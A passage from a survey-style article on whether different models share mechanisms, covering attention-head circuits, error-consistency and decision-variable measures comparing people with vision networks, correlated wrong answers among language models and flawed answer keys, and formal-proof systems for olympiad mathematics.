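| Indirect object | Previous-token heads (−82) | S-inhibition heads (−32) | Name movers (−18) |
| Later year | Heads that look at the starting year (−69) | No group; only the margin between answers shrank | Previous-token heads (−6) |
| Next in sequence | Heads selected for looking at the latest item (−38); previous-token heads (−28) | Heads that look at the latest item (−81) | Previous-token heads (−58) |
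| Person's city | Heads selected for looking at the city (+37) | Previous-token heads (−32) | Previous-token heads (−38) |

Xu sorts groups of heads into five classes. A group can be the *primary cause* of success on a task, a *secondary cause*, or a *correlate*, which attends to the right words but isn't needed. It can also be an *interferer*, whose removal improves performance, as with the +37 in the table, or *null*, with no more effect than random heads. The name movers in Pythia 1B attend to "Mary" just as those in GPT-2 do, but accuracy rose by 7 points without them, so Xu classes them as a correlate.

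He concludes that for models of this size, the question "what is the circuit for capability X" is malformed because it presupposes one answer. He compares it to asking for "the protein for vision", when vertebrates, cephalopods and arthropods see with different proteins. He thinks researchers should ask what kinds of solution exist and how they are related.

The grid supports a weaker conclusion than this. Xu reports that no two cells have the same primary group with a similar effect, but OLMo and OLMoE both rely most on previous-token heads to recall the city, with losses of 32 and 38 points. More importantly, finding the group whose disruption causes the most damage does not identify the algorithm. Previous-token heads were also part of the GPT-2 circuit, where they supply information to later heads. Interrupting any step of a procedure makes it fail, and the worst damage may occur where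 the model has the fewest backups.

When Xu removed Pythia 1B's name movers and S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points and the model favoured the wrong name. Pythia 1B may use much the same steps as GPT-2, with a different weak point. OLMo and OLMoE are harder to explain this way, since they did better at the indirect-object task without their previous-token heads, by 6 and 26 points respectively.

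Each model also comes from a single training run, so chance could account for some of the differences between families. In Xu's test, GPT-2 small scored the right name above the other only 57% of the time, compared with 99.3% in Wang and colleagues' test on very similar sentences. The right name was the model's top prediction 13% of the time in Xu's test, while *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7%. GPT-2 is not in the grid, but these unexplained discrepancies are a reason to replicate Xu's results.

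### Circuits that recur

Other researchers have found the same circuit in more than one model. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed Pythia models through training on 300 billion tokens. Individual heads changed function during training, but the three steps of the indirect-object algorithm stayed the same. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped acting as one at 30 billion, while other heads replaced it and performance held steady. The researchers found the same three steps in models from 160 million to 2.8 billion weights, with minor variations such as the absence of duplicate-token heads in the smallest.

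That range of sizes includes Xu's Pythia 1B, where name movers seemed unnecessary. The results may conflict because the methods differ. Tigges and colleagues measured how much each type of head contributes to the gap between the two names' scores, while Xu mainly measured whether the right name scored higher, which can stay the same while the gap shrinks. Tigges and colleagues studied only one model family, so their results don't contradict Xu's claim about differences between families. They also warn that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of algorithms.

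Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, found the indirect-object circuit again in GPT-2 Medium, a larger model from the same family as GPT-2 small. They then gave GPT-2 Medium a task that looks quite different, in which it reads the colours of three objects and has to name the colour of one. Of the 32 most important heads across the two tasks, 25 were important in both. The main difference was that the colour task used heads that indicate which word to copy, while the indirect-object task used S-inhibition heads, which indicate which word to ignore.

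GPT-2 Medium answered 49.6% of the colour questions correctly. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in the indirect-object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the known circuit. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than a count of shared heads, because the researchers used what they had learned from one task to improve performance on another.

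Merullo and colleagues compared the most important heads in two tasks and found that 78% were shared. Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for different connections within one task, and found that 4.1% of edges were shared. Both results are compatible with a model that has a stable set of specialised heads and many routes between them.

*Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, from October 2026, concludes from earlier work that researchers should not assume that a circuit will or won't be reused in a new setting, so each case has to be tested. In its own experiments, attention heads selected on a symbolic task also had an effect on a version of the task in ordinary language. Both versions required a yes-or-no answer, so the overlap may be only in the final step of producing that answer.

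## Comparing which images people and networks get wrong

A researcher can show a person and a network the same pictures and compare their mistakes. Unlike activation patching and ablation, this doesn't require access to internals, which researchers don't have for a human volunteer.

Accuracy alone doesn't show which images a person or a network gets wrong. Suppose each recognises the objects in 90 out of 100 pictures. They may have missed the same ten, or the person may have missed ten dim pictures and the network ten that people find easy. If they missed the same ten, they are more likely to rely on similar features of the images.

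### Error consistency

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure of this overlap called *error consistency*. It applies Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare questionnaire answers, to whether each response is right or wrong. The observed agreement, $c_{\text{obs}}$, is the proportion of images that both observers get right or both get wrong. The expected agreement is what two observers with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$ would reach if their errors were unrelated:

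$$c_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2).$$

Kappa is the agreement beyond this level, as a proportion of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Two observers with 90% accuracy have an expected agreement of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. On 100 images, each makes ten errors, and kappa depends on how many images they both get wrong.

| Errors in common | Observed agreement | Kappa |
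|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |

Kappa is only slightly negative when two observers share no errors, because unrelated observers would share just one on average. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) prove that, for observers with equal accuracy, kappa is the proportion of responses that one would have to copy from the other while answering independently the rest of the time. An observer who copied 44% of the time would get a kappa of 0.44.

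Geirhos and colleagues regard similar errors as necessary, but not sufficient, for two observers to be using the same strategy, by which they mean the same algorithm. Quicksort and mergesort, for example, sort a list by different steps but always produce the same output. A low kappa isn't conclusive either, because two people who see in the same way will still get different pictures wrong when their attention lapses. It is therefore useful to compare how consistent networks are with people to how consistent people are with one another.

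### People and networks in 2020

Geirhos and colleagues compared people with sixteen convolutional networks, which scan an image with small learned filters. All the networks had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On ordinary photographs, people and networks were both about 96% accurate, so they made too few errors for a good comparison.

The researchers therefore concentrated on altered images, using ten people's answers from an earlier experiment. The participants had seen each image for a fifth of a second and chosen one of 16 categories, such as car, dog or chair. The images were 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin.

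On the cue-conflict images, the average kappa between two people was 0.331. The average between people and ResNet-50, a standard network, was only 0.068. CORnet-S, a network designed to resemble the primate visual system, averaged 0.066 with people, but its kappa with ResNet-50 was 0.711. On line drawings, the highest kappa of all, 0.793, was between two networks, one with 18 layers and the other with 121.

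For all three types of altered image, networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another. Their consistency with people was close to zero on line drawings and cue-conflict images, but higher on silhouettes. Networks that did better on ImageNet made errors more like people's on silhouettes and less like people's on ordinary photographs, with no trend on line drawings or cue-conflict images. Geirhos and colleagues concluded that the networks all used fairly similar strategies, which were very different from the human one.

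### What distorts kappa

Kappa is meant to remove the effect of accuracy, but it does so fully only when the two observers are equally accurate. Suppose one observer gets 90 of 100 images right and the other gets 60. Their errors overlap most when the weaker observer misses all 10 images that the stronger one misses, along with 30 others. Even then, the observed agreement is only 0.70. The expected agreement is 0.58, so kappa is at most 0.29. In the 2020 study, people averaged 75% on silhouettes and networks 54%, which limits kappa to at most 0.56.

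The measure fails near perfect scores. If one observer makes no errors, kappa is zero whatever the other one misses, and if neither makes any, the formula divides zero by zero. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) calculates the highest possible kappa for a widely used benchmark with 17 sets of altered images. No network could average more than 0.674 with people, and only one with 67% accuracy could reach that. As accuracy approaches 100%, the highest possible kappa falls to zero. A network that becomes much better than people will therefore seem less human by this measure, however it works.

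Klein and colleagues recommend choosing images that people get right half the time. Kappa then equals the proportion of copied responses, even if the network's accuracy differs from people's. In their practical advice, they accept an accuracy of around 75%, but never more than 90%.

Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues simulated pairs of observers with a true kappa of 0.5 and found that, with 400 images, the 95% confidence interval was about 0.2 wide. That is roughly the size of the difference that earlier work had found between people and networks. The interval was even wider for observers whose accuracy was close to perfect or to chance. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 trials per observer. The 2020 cue-conflict test met that number, but the tests with line drawings and silhouettes did not.

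When they recalculated the results of 52 networks on the same benchmark, every network's interval overlapped with those of its neighbours in the ranking. The data were not enough to show which of two similarly ranked networks was more humanlike, but they did confirm that people are more consistent with one another than networks are with people.

Finally, kappa does not measure which wrong answer an observer gives. If a person takes a blurred cat for a dog and a network takes it for a car, kappa counts this as agreement. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, therefore also measured how often two observers who were both wrong chose the same wrong category. When contrast was severely reduced, people largely got the same images wrong but seldom gave the same wrong answer.

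### Whether better models make more human errors

The errors of some recent models are about as consistent with people's errors as one person's are with another's. No network in the 2020 study reached that level. But more accurate models have not reliably made more humanlike errors.

By 2025, familiar distortions such as noise and blur were no longer a good test because the web images used to train models already included them. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) created six distortions that are very rare online. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of smaller pictures, and another covers it with unrelated stickers. They tested 58 models and ran 11,400 laboratory trials with 19 people. The best models performed about as well as the best people on three of the distortions and far better on the other three.

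Kappa between models and people ranged from about 0 to 0.4, similar to the range for older models on other images. Li and colleagues conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more humanlike, and that they probably use cues such as background pixels. They may be right, but similar ranges on different images are weak evidence about a trend. Where models were far more accurate than people, the gap in accuracy would also have lowered kappa.

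How closely a model's errors match people's also depends on how difficult the images are for people. Xu and colleagues reanalysed the older benchmark, grouping its images by how much each distortion lowered human accuracy and leaving out those on which people were guessing. Overall, the errors of vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, were the most similar to people's. Convolutional networks matched people's errors more closely than vision transformers did on mildly distorted images but less closely on severely distorted ones, a reversal that a single average over all levels of distortion would hide. With heavy blur or noise, the convolutional networks' kappa with people fell almost to zero.

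*More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 45 models, including recent commercial ones, on *Gestalt grouping*, the way people organise parts into wholes, for instance by seeing dots of the same colour as a group. It compared errors on 80 of the silhouettes from the 2020 study, using the same ten people's answers. The table shows some of the results. An *image encoder* is a network that only turns an image into a list of numbers, so the researchers had to add a simple classifier to get an answer from it.

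| Observer | Type | Accuracy | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (average) | | 71.9% | 0.489 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Commercial model | 77.5% | 0.589 |
| GPT-5.4-Pro | Commercial model | 85.1% | 0.493 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | Open vision-language model | 70.0% | 0.452 |
| SigLIP-B/16 | Image encoder | 83.8% | 0.365 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Commercial model | 81.2% | 0.329 |
| ResNet-50 | Image encoder | 73.8% | 0.315 |
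| BEiT-B/16 | Image encoder | 36.2% | 0.172 |

Of the 45 models, 34 were more accurate than the average person, but only four of these, all commercial, reached the average kappa between two people. The median kappa of the other 30 was 78% of the human average.

The paper's title overstates this result. Across all 45 models, those with higher accuracy tended to have a slightly higher kappa, with a rank correlation of 0.38. Among the 34 that beat the human average, accuracy and kappa were almost unrelated in the published scores. Higher accuracy therefore did not make models less human-like on this task, but it was a poor guide to which models were human-like.

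Eighty images are also far fewer than the 1,000 that Klein and colleagues recommend, so chance may account for much of the variation in kappa between Claude Opus 4.5 (0.431), 4.6 (0.589), 4.7 (0.329) and 4.8 (0.389).

Scores also depend on how researchers get answers from a network. Athreya and Malladi fitted each encoder's classifier to the other 80 silhouettes, and ResNet-50 then got 73.8% right. The networks in the 2020 study, which included a ResNet-50, averaged 54% on the full set without such fitting. Some of the apparent progress on silhouettes since 2020 may therefore come from the fitting rather than the models.

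### Blurring the images

Wolff and colleagues made the errors of a large vision-language model, OpenCLIP ViT-H-14, more like people's by blurring the benchmark images, without changing the network. Its kappa with people rose from 0.28 to 0.37, more than halfway to the 0.43 found between people. Its accuracy fell from 78% to 72%, the same as the human average, and this closer match in accuracy would account for some of the gain in kappa.

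Their main explanation is that people never received the fine detail that the network used. The eye and the first stages of visual processing filter out much of it, especially when an image appears for a fifth of a second. The amount of blur that worked best for the network closely matched this filtering.

Researchers had earlier used Imagen, a model built to generate images, to classify images, and it reached a kappa of 0.31, the highest on record at the time. They suggested that learning to generate images might make a model process images more as people do. But Imagen also shrinks each image to 64 × 64 pixels. When Wolff and colleagues shrank images in the same way for OpenCLIP, which does not generate images, its kappa rose to 0.35.

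Two observers who process information similarly can therefore still make different errors if they receive different information. A low kappa doesn't show whether this or a difference in algorithm is the cause. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) compares descriptions of scenes by people and by a decade of vision-language models. In the newest group of models, the only type of error that remained significant suggested that these models sometimes rely on different parts of the image than people do.

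### Decision variable correlation

Kappa counts a narrow miss the same as a large error, and it cannot compare observers who make no errors. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (Qian, Geisler and Wei, 2025) avoids both problems by comparing the evidence behind each decision. When deciding between "cat" and "dog", an observer can be thought of as giving each image a score, called a *decision variable*, and answering "cat" if the score is above some threshold. Decision variable correlation measures how closely two observers' scores agree from image to image.

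Suppose the threshold is zero and a network gives four pictures of cats scores of 9, 7, 3 and 1. If a second network gives them 8, 6, 4 and 2, the correlation is 0.99. If it gives them 2, 4, 6 and 8, the correlation is −0.99, because the pictures with the highest scores from one network have the lowest scores from the other. All the answers are right in both cases, so kappa is undefined.

Qian and colleagues obtain the scores from brain recordings or from one of a network's last layers. For each pair of categories, they find the weighted sum of the activity that best separates the two and use its value for each image as the score. They calculate the correlation within each category, so that the obvious difference between categories such as cats and dogs doesn't inflate it, and average over all the pairs.

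Noisy recordings make two observers look less alike than they are. To correct for this, the researchers split each observer's neurons or units into two halves and check how well the halves agree. If two observers correlate at 0.4 and each observer's halves correlate at 0.8, the corrected correlation is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5.

The researchers applied the method to recordings of 100 neurons from each of two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of animals, cars, faces and other objects. The correlation was 0.57 between the two monkeys and averaged 0.29 between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on the standard ImageNet collection. The networks were about as similar to one another as the two monkeys were to each other.

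This partly revises the 2020 results, in which networks' errors had seemed far more alike than people's errors and almost unrelated to them. Qian and colleagues traced the discrepancy partly to the gap in accuracy between people and networks, which had limited the kappa between them. The other cause was how the earlier researchers had converted each network's 1,000 ImageNet categories into 16 broad ones, which made the networks choose some answers much too often on line drawings.

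A shared bias of this kind raises kappa. If two networks both answer "clock" too readily, both will tend to be right about clocks and wrong about everything else, even if they judge individual images differently. When Qian and colleagues used a separately fitted classifier to get the answers instead, the kappas broadly agreed with the new measure. The earlier evidence that all these networks share one strategy was therefore partly due to how the researchers had obtained the networks' answers. The evidence that networks differ from primates is more secure, since it appears with both measures.

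Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to the monkeys when similarity was measured by decision variable correlation. Across the 43 networks, the correlation between accuracy and similarity was −0.70. Networks trained on larger collections had an average similarity of only 0.24. Earlier studies using kappa had found such networks more humanlike. Qian and colleagues suggest that this was because the networks cope better with distorted images, which brings their accuracy closer to people's and so allows a higher kappa.

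In *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology*, Linsley, Feng and Serre (2025) report a similar decline across three sets of neural and behavioural data. They say networks grew more like the primate visual system as they became more accurate, until the most accurate ones began to diverge from it. These findings do not directly contradict the high kappas of some commercial models on silhouettes. Qian and colleagues did not test those models and compared networks with monkeys' neurons rather than with people's answers.

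The new measure also has weaknesses. Qian and colleagues used only two monkeys, which viewed the images without classifying them, so the researchers calculated the scores instead of taking them from the animals' decisions. The method in this form also requires internal recordings, which outside researchers cannot get from most commercial models. Even a perfect correlation would not establish a shared algorithm. One network might judge cats by their outline and another by their fur, and their scores would still agree if the pictures with the clearest outlines also showed the fur most clearly.

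## Language models that give the same wrong answers

Two language models can miss the same multiple-choice question but choose different wrong options, a difference that kappa doesn't measure. Researchers have compared hundreds of models by which wrong options they choose. Models from different companies choose the same wrong option much more often than they would by guessing randomly, but this could have several causes other than a shared mechanism.

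### A measure that distinguishes wrong answers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA, for chance adjusted probabilistic agreement. It has the same form as kappa,

$$\kappa_p = \frac{c^p_{\text{obs}} - c^p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c^p_{\text{exp}}},$$

but defines observed and expected agreement differently. A language model gives each option a probability, and CAPA uses all of these probabilities instead of only the model's top choice. For a set of questions *D*, where question *x* has the options *O*(*x*), the observed agreement is

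$$c^p_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\ \sum_{o \in O(x)} p_1(o)\,p_2(o).$$

This is how often the two models would give the same answer if each drew its answers at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement is

$$c^p_{\text{exp}} = \bar{p}_1\bar{p}_2 + (1-\bar{p}_1)(1-\bar{p}_2)\,\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\frac{1}{|O(x)|-1},$$

where $\bar{p}_1$ and $\bar{p}_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the right option. The first term covers chance agreement on the right answer. The second covers chance agreement on a wrong one, and assumes that all the wrong options are equally attractive.

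Suppose two models answer 100 questions with four options each, and are certain of every answer. Both get 80 right and miss the same 20. Their expected agreement is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 / 3, or about 0.653. Their CAPA then depends on how many of the 20 missed questions they give the same wrong answer to.

| Same wrong option chosen on | Observed agreement | Error consistency | CAPA |
|---|---|---|---|
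| All 20 missed questions | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 of the 20 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.71 |
| None of the 20 | 0.80 | 1 | 0.42 |

Even in the last row CAPA is well above zero, because the models still miss the same questions.

Because CAPA uses probabilities, it can give a low score to models that are unsure, even if they are identical. Take two copies of a model that always gives 70% to the right option and 10% to each of the other three. Their observed and expected agreement are both 0.52, so their CAPA is zero. Goel and colleagues also calculated a version that uses only each model's top choice, and found the same main trend.

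### Agreement among more accurate models

Goel and colleagues found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. They took the published answers of 130 models to two collections of hard questions and sorted the models into five groups by accuracy. They compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group, since a developer often builds one model from another. Their similarity measure, CAPA, rose with accuracy on both collections, and in all 14 subjects of the larger one, MMLU-Pro. CAPA was only slightly higher on the hardest questions, so they do not think question difficulty explains the trend.

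The rise was steeper among models trained to follow instructions, perhaps because developers use similar examples for this training. A small comparison of architectures had a similar result. It included a version of Falcon3 built on Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running memory.

| Pair of models | CAPA before instruction training | CAPA after |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon3 Mamba and Falcon3 transformer | 0.06 | 0.11 |
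| Falcon3 Mamba and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| Falcon3 transformer and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Goel and colleagues suggest that architecture may matter less than training data. The first column fits this, since the two Falcon3 models are the most alike despite their different architectures. In the second column, however, the two transformers are the most alike, even though they come from different developers. Falcon3 Mamba has no attention heads, so any overlap between its errors and a transformer's can't come from a shared circuit of attention heads like the one for completing names.

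Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used a simpler measure. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and calculated how often the two chose the same wrong option. Their main data came from two public leaderboards.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Agreement if wrong choices were random | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
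| HuggingFace | 349 | 12,032 | 12.7% | 42.3% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33.3% | 60% |

Every pair of models on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have by choosing at random. In a third experiment, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their deviations from human ratings were also correlated.

Kim and colleagues then looked for features that predict agreement. On HuggingFace, sharing a developer raised agreement by 6.6 percentage points and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also agreed more. On Helm, where the architecture is often secret, sharing a developer added only 2.2 points, but accuracy had a larger effect than on HuggingFace. They estimate that two Helm models that are each one standard deviation above average in accuracy agree about 14 points more often than two average models, compared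 with 5 points on HuggingFace.

Better models might agree on wrong answers more often just because they know more. If two models guess at random among three wrong options, they match a third of the time. If both rule out the same option, they match half the time, and if both rule out the same two, they always match. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although more accurate models may tend to choose those closer to correct.

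Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 stood out among the pairs. Both missed about 22% of the Helm questions, or some 3,100, and they chose the same wrong option on all but about four of them (99.87%). Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

### Newer models

Studies from 2026 find similar overlap in newer models. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 15 models from nine developers, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.40 when they had the same developer and 0.38 when they did not. On a mixture of easier tests, the figures were 0.53 and 0.46. Using models from different developers therefore does little to make their errors independent. However, Chen scored answers only as right or wrong, so differences in question difficulty alone could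 explain these correlations.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better, so any two models that were both wrong had made the same choice. Errors had a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between Google's Gemini models, but only 0.07 between leading models and models with openly available weights. The leading models seem to have something in common that the others lack, but the experiment does not identify it.

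When the questions have more options, newer models still tend to choose the same wrong one. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found 15 graduate-level science questions that both GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 got wrong. The two models gave the same wrong answer to ten (67%), compared with the 31% expected from how often each model chose each letter. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and found that those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model.

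None of these comparisons fully accounts for the possibility that one wrong option is more tempting than the rest. Tieman and Markou (2026) did so in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*. They asked 38 models questions from ten tests, repeating each question five times. For every pair of models, they estimated chance agreement from how often the other 36, when wrong, gave the same answer as one another. Agreement was still above chance by about 0.14, on a scale with a maximum of 1. But this baseline doesn't adjust for some questions being harder than others, so shared difficulty may explain part of the excess.

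Tieman and Markou also used a text-compression program to measure how much structure two models' answers to open-ended prompts share. The pairs that shared the most had an excess of 0.167 on the ten tests, and those that shared the least had 0.086. Tieman and Markou take this as a sign of how similar the underlying processes are, but accept that no finite set of outputs identifies a unique mechanism.

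### Wrong answer keys

If a question's answer key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to have made the same mistake. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked for such questions in the answers of 114 models to seven widely used tests. Stronger models are normally more likely than weaker ones to match the key, so Land and Bikel tested whether the opposite pattern fitted the answers to each question better. It did for 874 of 19,164 questions. About 81% of these had a wrong key or no single best answer, according to a check that itself relied on strong models.

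Even a few mistakes in a benchmark's answer key can make better models look more alike. Suppose the key is wrong for 30 of 1,000 four-option questions, and two models err independently and choose among wrong options at random. If each model knows 60% of the answers, the two will give the same answer to about 36% of the questions on which both are marked wrong. If each knows 95%, that figure rises to about 89%, because most of their shared "errors" are then correct answers marked wrong. Real models share more genuine errors than this, so mistakes in the key will usually account for a smaller part of their agreement.

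Several 2026 studies found questions on which multiple models were all marked wrong. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), for 8.9% of the questions, all the vision-language models that gave a usable answer gave the same one, and it contradicted the answer key. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) describes a chemistry question on which four models from different families all answered 1,900 kilojoules per mole. The key had 11.44 kilojoules per gram, which is the same quantity in other units. Chen found that all 67 models in a larger comparison failed the same 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems. Those problems aren't multiple choice, so a tempting wrong option can't explain the failures, but a wrong key or faulty grading might. For this reason, experts in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) separated genuine errors from faulty questions and from correct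 answers that the grading software had rejected.

Wrong answer keys explain only part of the shared error. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked small models to estimate quantities and found a correlation of 0.59 between the errors of different models. An audit found 5.5% of the reference answers questionable, but removing them changed the models' average error on each question by only about 5%.

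A shared habit can also be mistaken for a shared gap in knowledge. In *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, Ali (2026) found that the largest pattern in the errors of 24 models, apart from overall skill, came from a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the preference stayed with the letter instead of following the answer. Most of this pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B.

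### Questions that are hard for people

People and models often find different questions hard. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) estimated the difficulty of exam questions from the answers of 21 models and found that many questions people struggle with were trivial for the models, especially in medical licensing exams. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) compared how hard questions were for models with several human-based measures of difficulty. The correlations were weak on a set of school science questions and mostly absent or negative on MMLU-Pro.

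Models and people are more alike in which wrong options they choose. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) used reading-comprehension questions with three wrong options each. The models' most popular wrong option was also the most popular among people on 53.9% of the questions, compared with 34.9% by chance. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) also found a moderate correlation between the probabilities models give to wrong options and students' choices, about as strong for small models as for large ones. Test writers often design wrong options to attract people who partly understand the question. That design could also lead a model to choose them, even if it reaches its answer in a very different way.

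### What matching and differing errors show

Exam researchers have used matching wrong answers to detect cheating since at least the 1970s, as the work cited in *A derivation of the optimal answer-copying index and some applications* (2014) shows. The reasoning relies on a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation under one explanation divided by its probability under another. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026), which applies this reasoning to students who copy from AI systems, notes that a match is most informative when it is common among students who copied and rare among those who did not.

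The same reasoning applies to mechanisms. Suppose that when two models with the same mechanism and the same knowledge are both wrong, they choose the same wrong option 95% of the time, and differ the rest of the time because of randomness in how they pick answers. How strongly a match suggests a shared mechanism then depends on how often models with different mechanisms would also match. The table uses invented but plausible figures for a question with three wrong options.

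| Situation | Chance of a match if mechanisms differ | A match favours one mechanism by | A mismatch favours different mechanisms by |
|---|---|---|---|
| All wrong options are equally attractive | 0.33 | 2.9 to 1 | 13 to 1 |
| One wrong option attracts 80% of errors | 0.66 | 1.4 to 1 | 6.8 to 1 |
| Both models learned the same mistake from similar text | 0.90 | 1.06 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| The key is wrong and both models know the answer | 0.95 | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |

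The ratios multiply across independent questions. Ten matching wrong answers favour a shared mechanism by about 35,000 to 1 if all wrong options are equally attractive, but by only 38 to 1 if one is tempting. If similar training text taught both models the same mistakes, the ratio is less than 2 to 1. Training one model on another's outputs has much the same effect, since the second model can pick up the first one's mistakes without copying its mechanism. The average agreement of 60% on Helm is weak evidence that the models work alike, because tempting options alone could produce it.

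The models text-unicorn and palmyra-x-v3 differed on only four questions. Even if separately built models matched on 90% of their shared errors, they would have differed on about 310. Unless the records are faulty, the two models very probably have a common origin, and so perhaps a common mechanism.

A mismatch is more informative than a match in every row of the table, except where the answer key is wrong, because two models with the same mechanism and knowledge should rarely differ. Researchers who study human test-takers rely on the same reasoning when they infer hidden groups from differences in which questions people find hard. For language models, the differences should persist when the researcher repeats each question and rotates its options, since otherwise they may come from chance or a preference for a particular answer letter. The models should also be about equally accurate, because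 a much less accurate model may be using the same mechanism less reliably.

Differences that pass these checks may still come from the facts each model has learned. Suppose two models are asked how old Charles Darwin was when *On the Origin of Species* appeared in 1859, and both subtract his year of birth from 1859. If one model has learned that he was born in 1807 and the other that he was born in 1811, they will give different wrong answers, 52 and 48, by the same procedure. A researcher could put the correct year, 1809, in the question. If both models then answer 50, they probably differed only in the birth year they had learned. If stable differences remain across many questions that supply all the necessary facts, different mechanisms become the better explanation.

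## Olympiad mathematics by formal proof and by written argument

Answers alone are weak evidence about mechanisms. In olympiad mathematics, however, developers have described how their systems work, so one can check whether systems known to use different methods also get different results. Contestants at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), an annual competition for school students, have two sessions of four and a half hours to solve six problems. Each solution needs a rigorous proof and earns up to 7 points, so a perfect score is 42.

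Some AI systems have reached high scores by searching for proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Others have done so by writing arguments in ordinary language, as contestants do.

### Searching for proofs in Lean

A Lean proof begins with a statement to prove, or *goal*. Each command, or *tactic*, either settles a goal or replaces it with new ones. For example, if the goal is to prove that $n^2 + n$ is even for every whole number *n*, a tactic might split it into two goals, one for even *n* and one for odd *n*. Once no goals remain, Lean's core program, the *kernel*, checks the complete proof.

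AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's system for the 2024 IMO, treats this process as a game. A network with three billion weights reads the current goals, suggests tactics and estimates how much of the proof remains (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, 2025). A search program tries the suggestions in Lean and explores the most promising ones. If a tactic splits a goal into two, the search must prove both, but it needs only one successful tactic for each.

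To train AlphaProof, a language model translated about one million problems from ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements, so even the mistranslated ones gave it practice.

At the 2024 contest, experts translated the five non-geometry problems into formal language by hand. When a problem asked for an unknown answer, the model Gemini 1.5 Pro proposed hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly refuted most of the wrong ones. AlphaProof then spent two to three days on each problem it solved, training on related versions, including simpler and more general ones. It proved problems 1, 2 and 6, the last of which only five human contestants solved, but failed on both problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arranging things. A separate system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two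 systems earned 28 points, one short of a gold medal.

In 2025, two systems added ordinary language to the search. One of them, Aristotle (Harmonic Team, 2025), starts with a language model that drafts a proof in words. The model breaks the draft into *lemmas*, or intermediate results, and translates them into Lean. A search like AlphaProof's, guided by a model with over 200 billion weights, then tries to prove the lemmas and the original problem. If it fails, the language model keeps the lemmas that were proved and proposes others. The system can also retrain on what it has tried between attempts.

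Seed-Prover, from the Chinese company ByteDance, writes an entire Lean proof at once and revises it in response to Lean's error messages. According to *Seed-Prover* (ByteDance's AI4Math team, 2025), for the hardest problems the system first proposes about 5,000 conjectures, such as that an unknown function never takes the same value twice, and tries to prove or disprove each one. After days of work it has several thousand proven facts, and it uses a few hundred of the most promising in the main proof.

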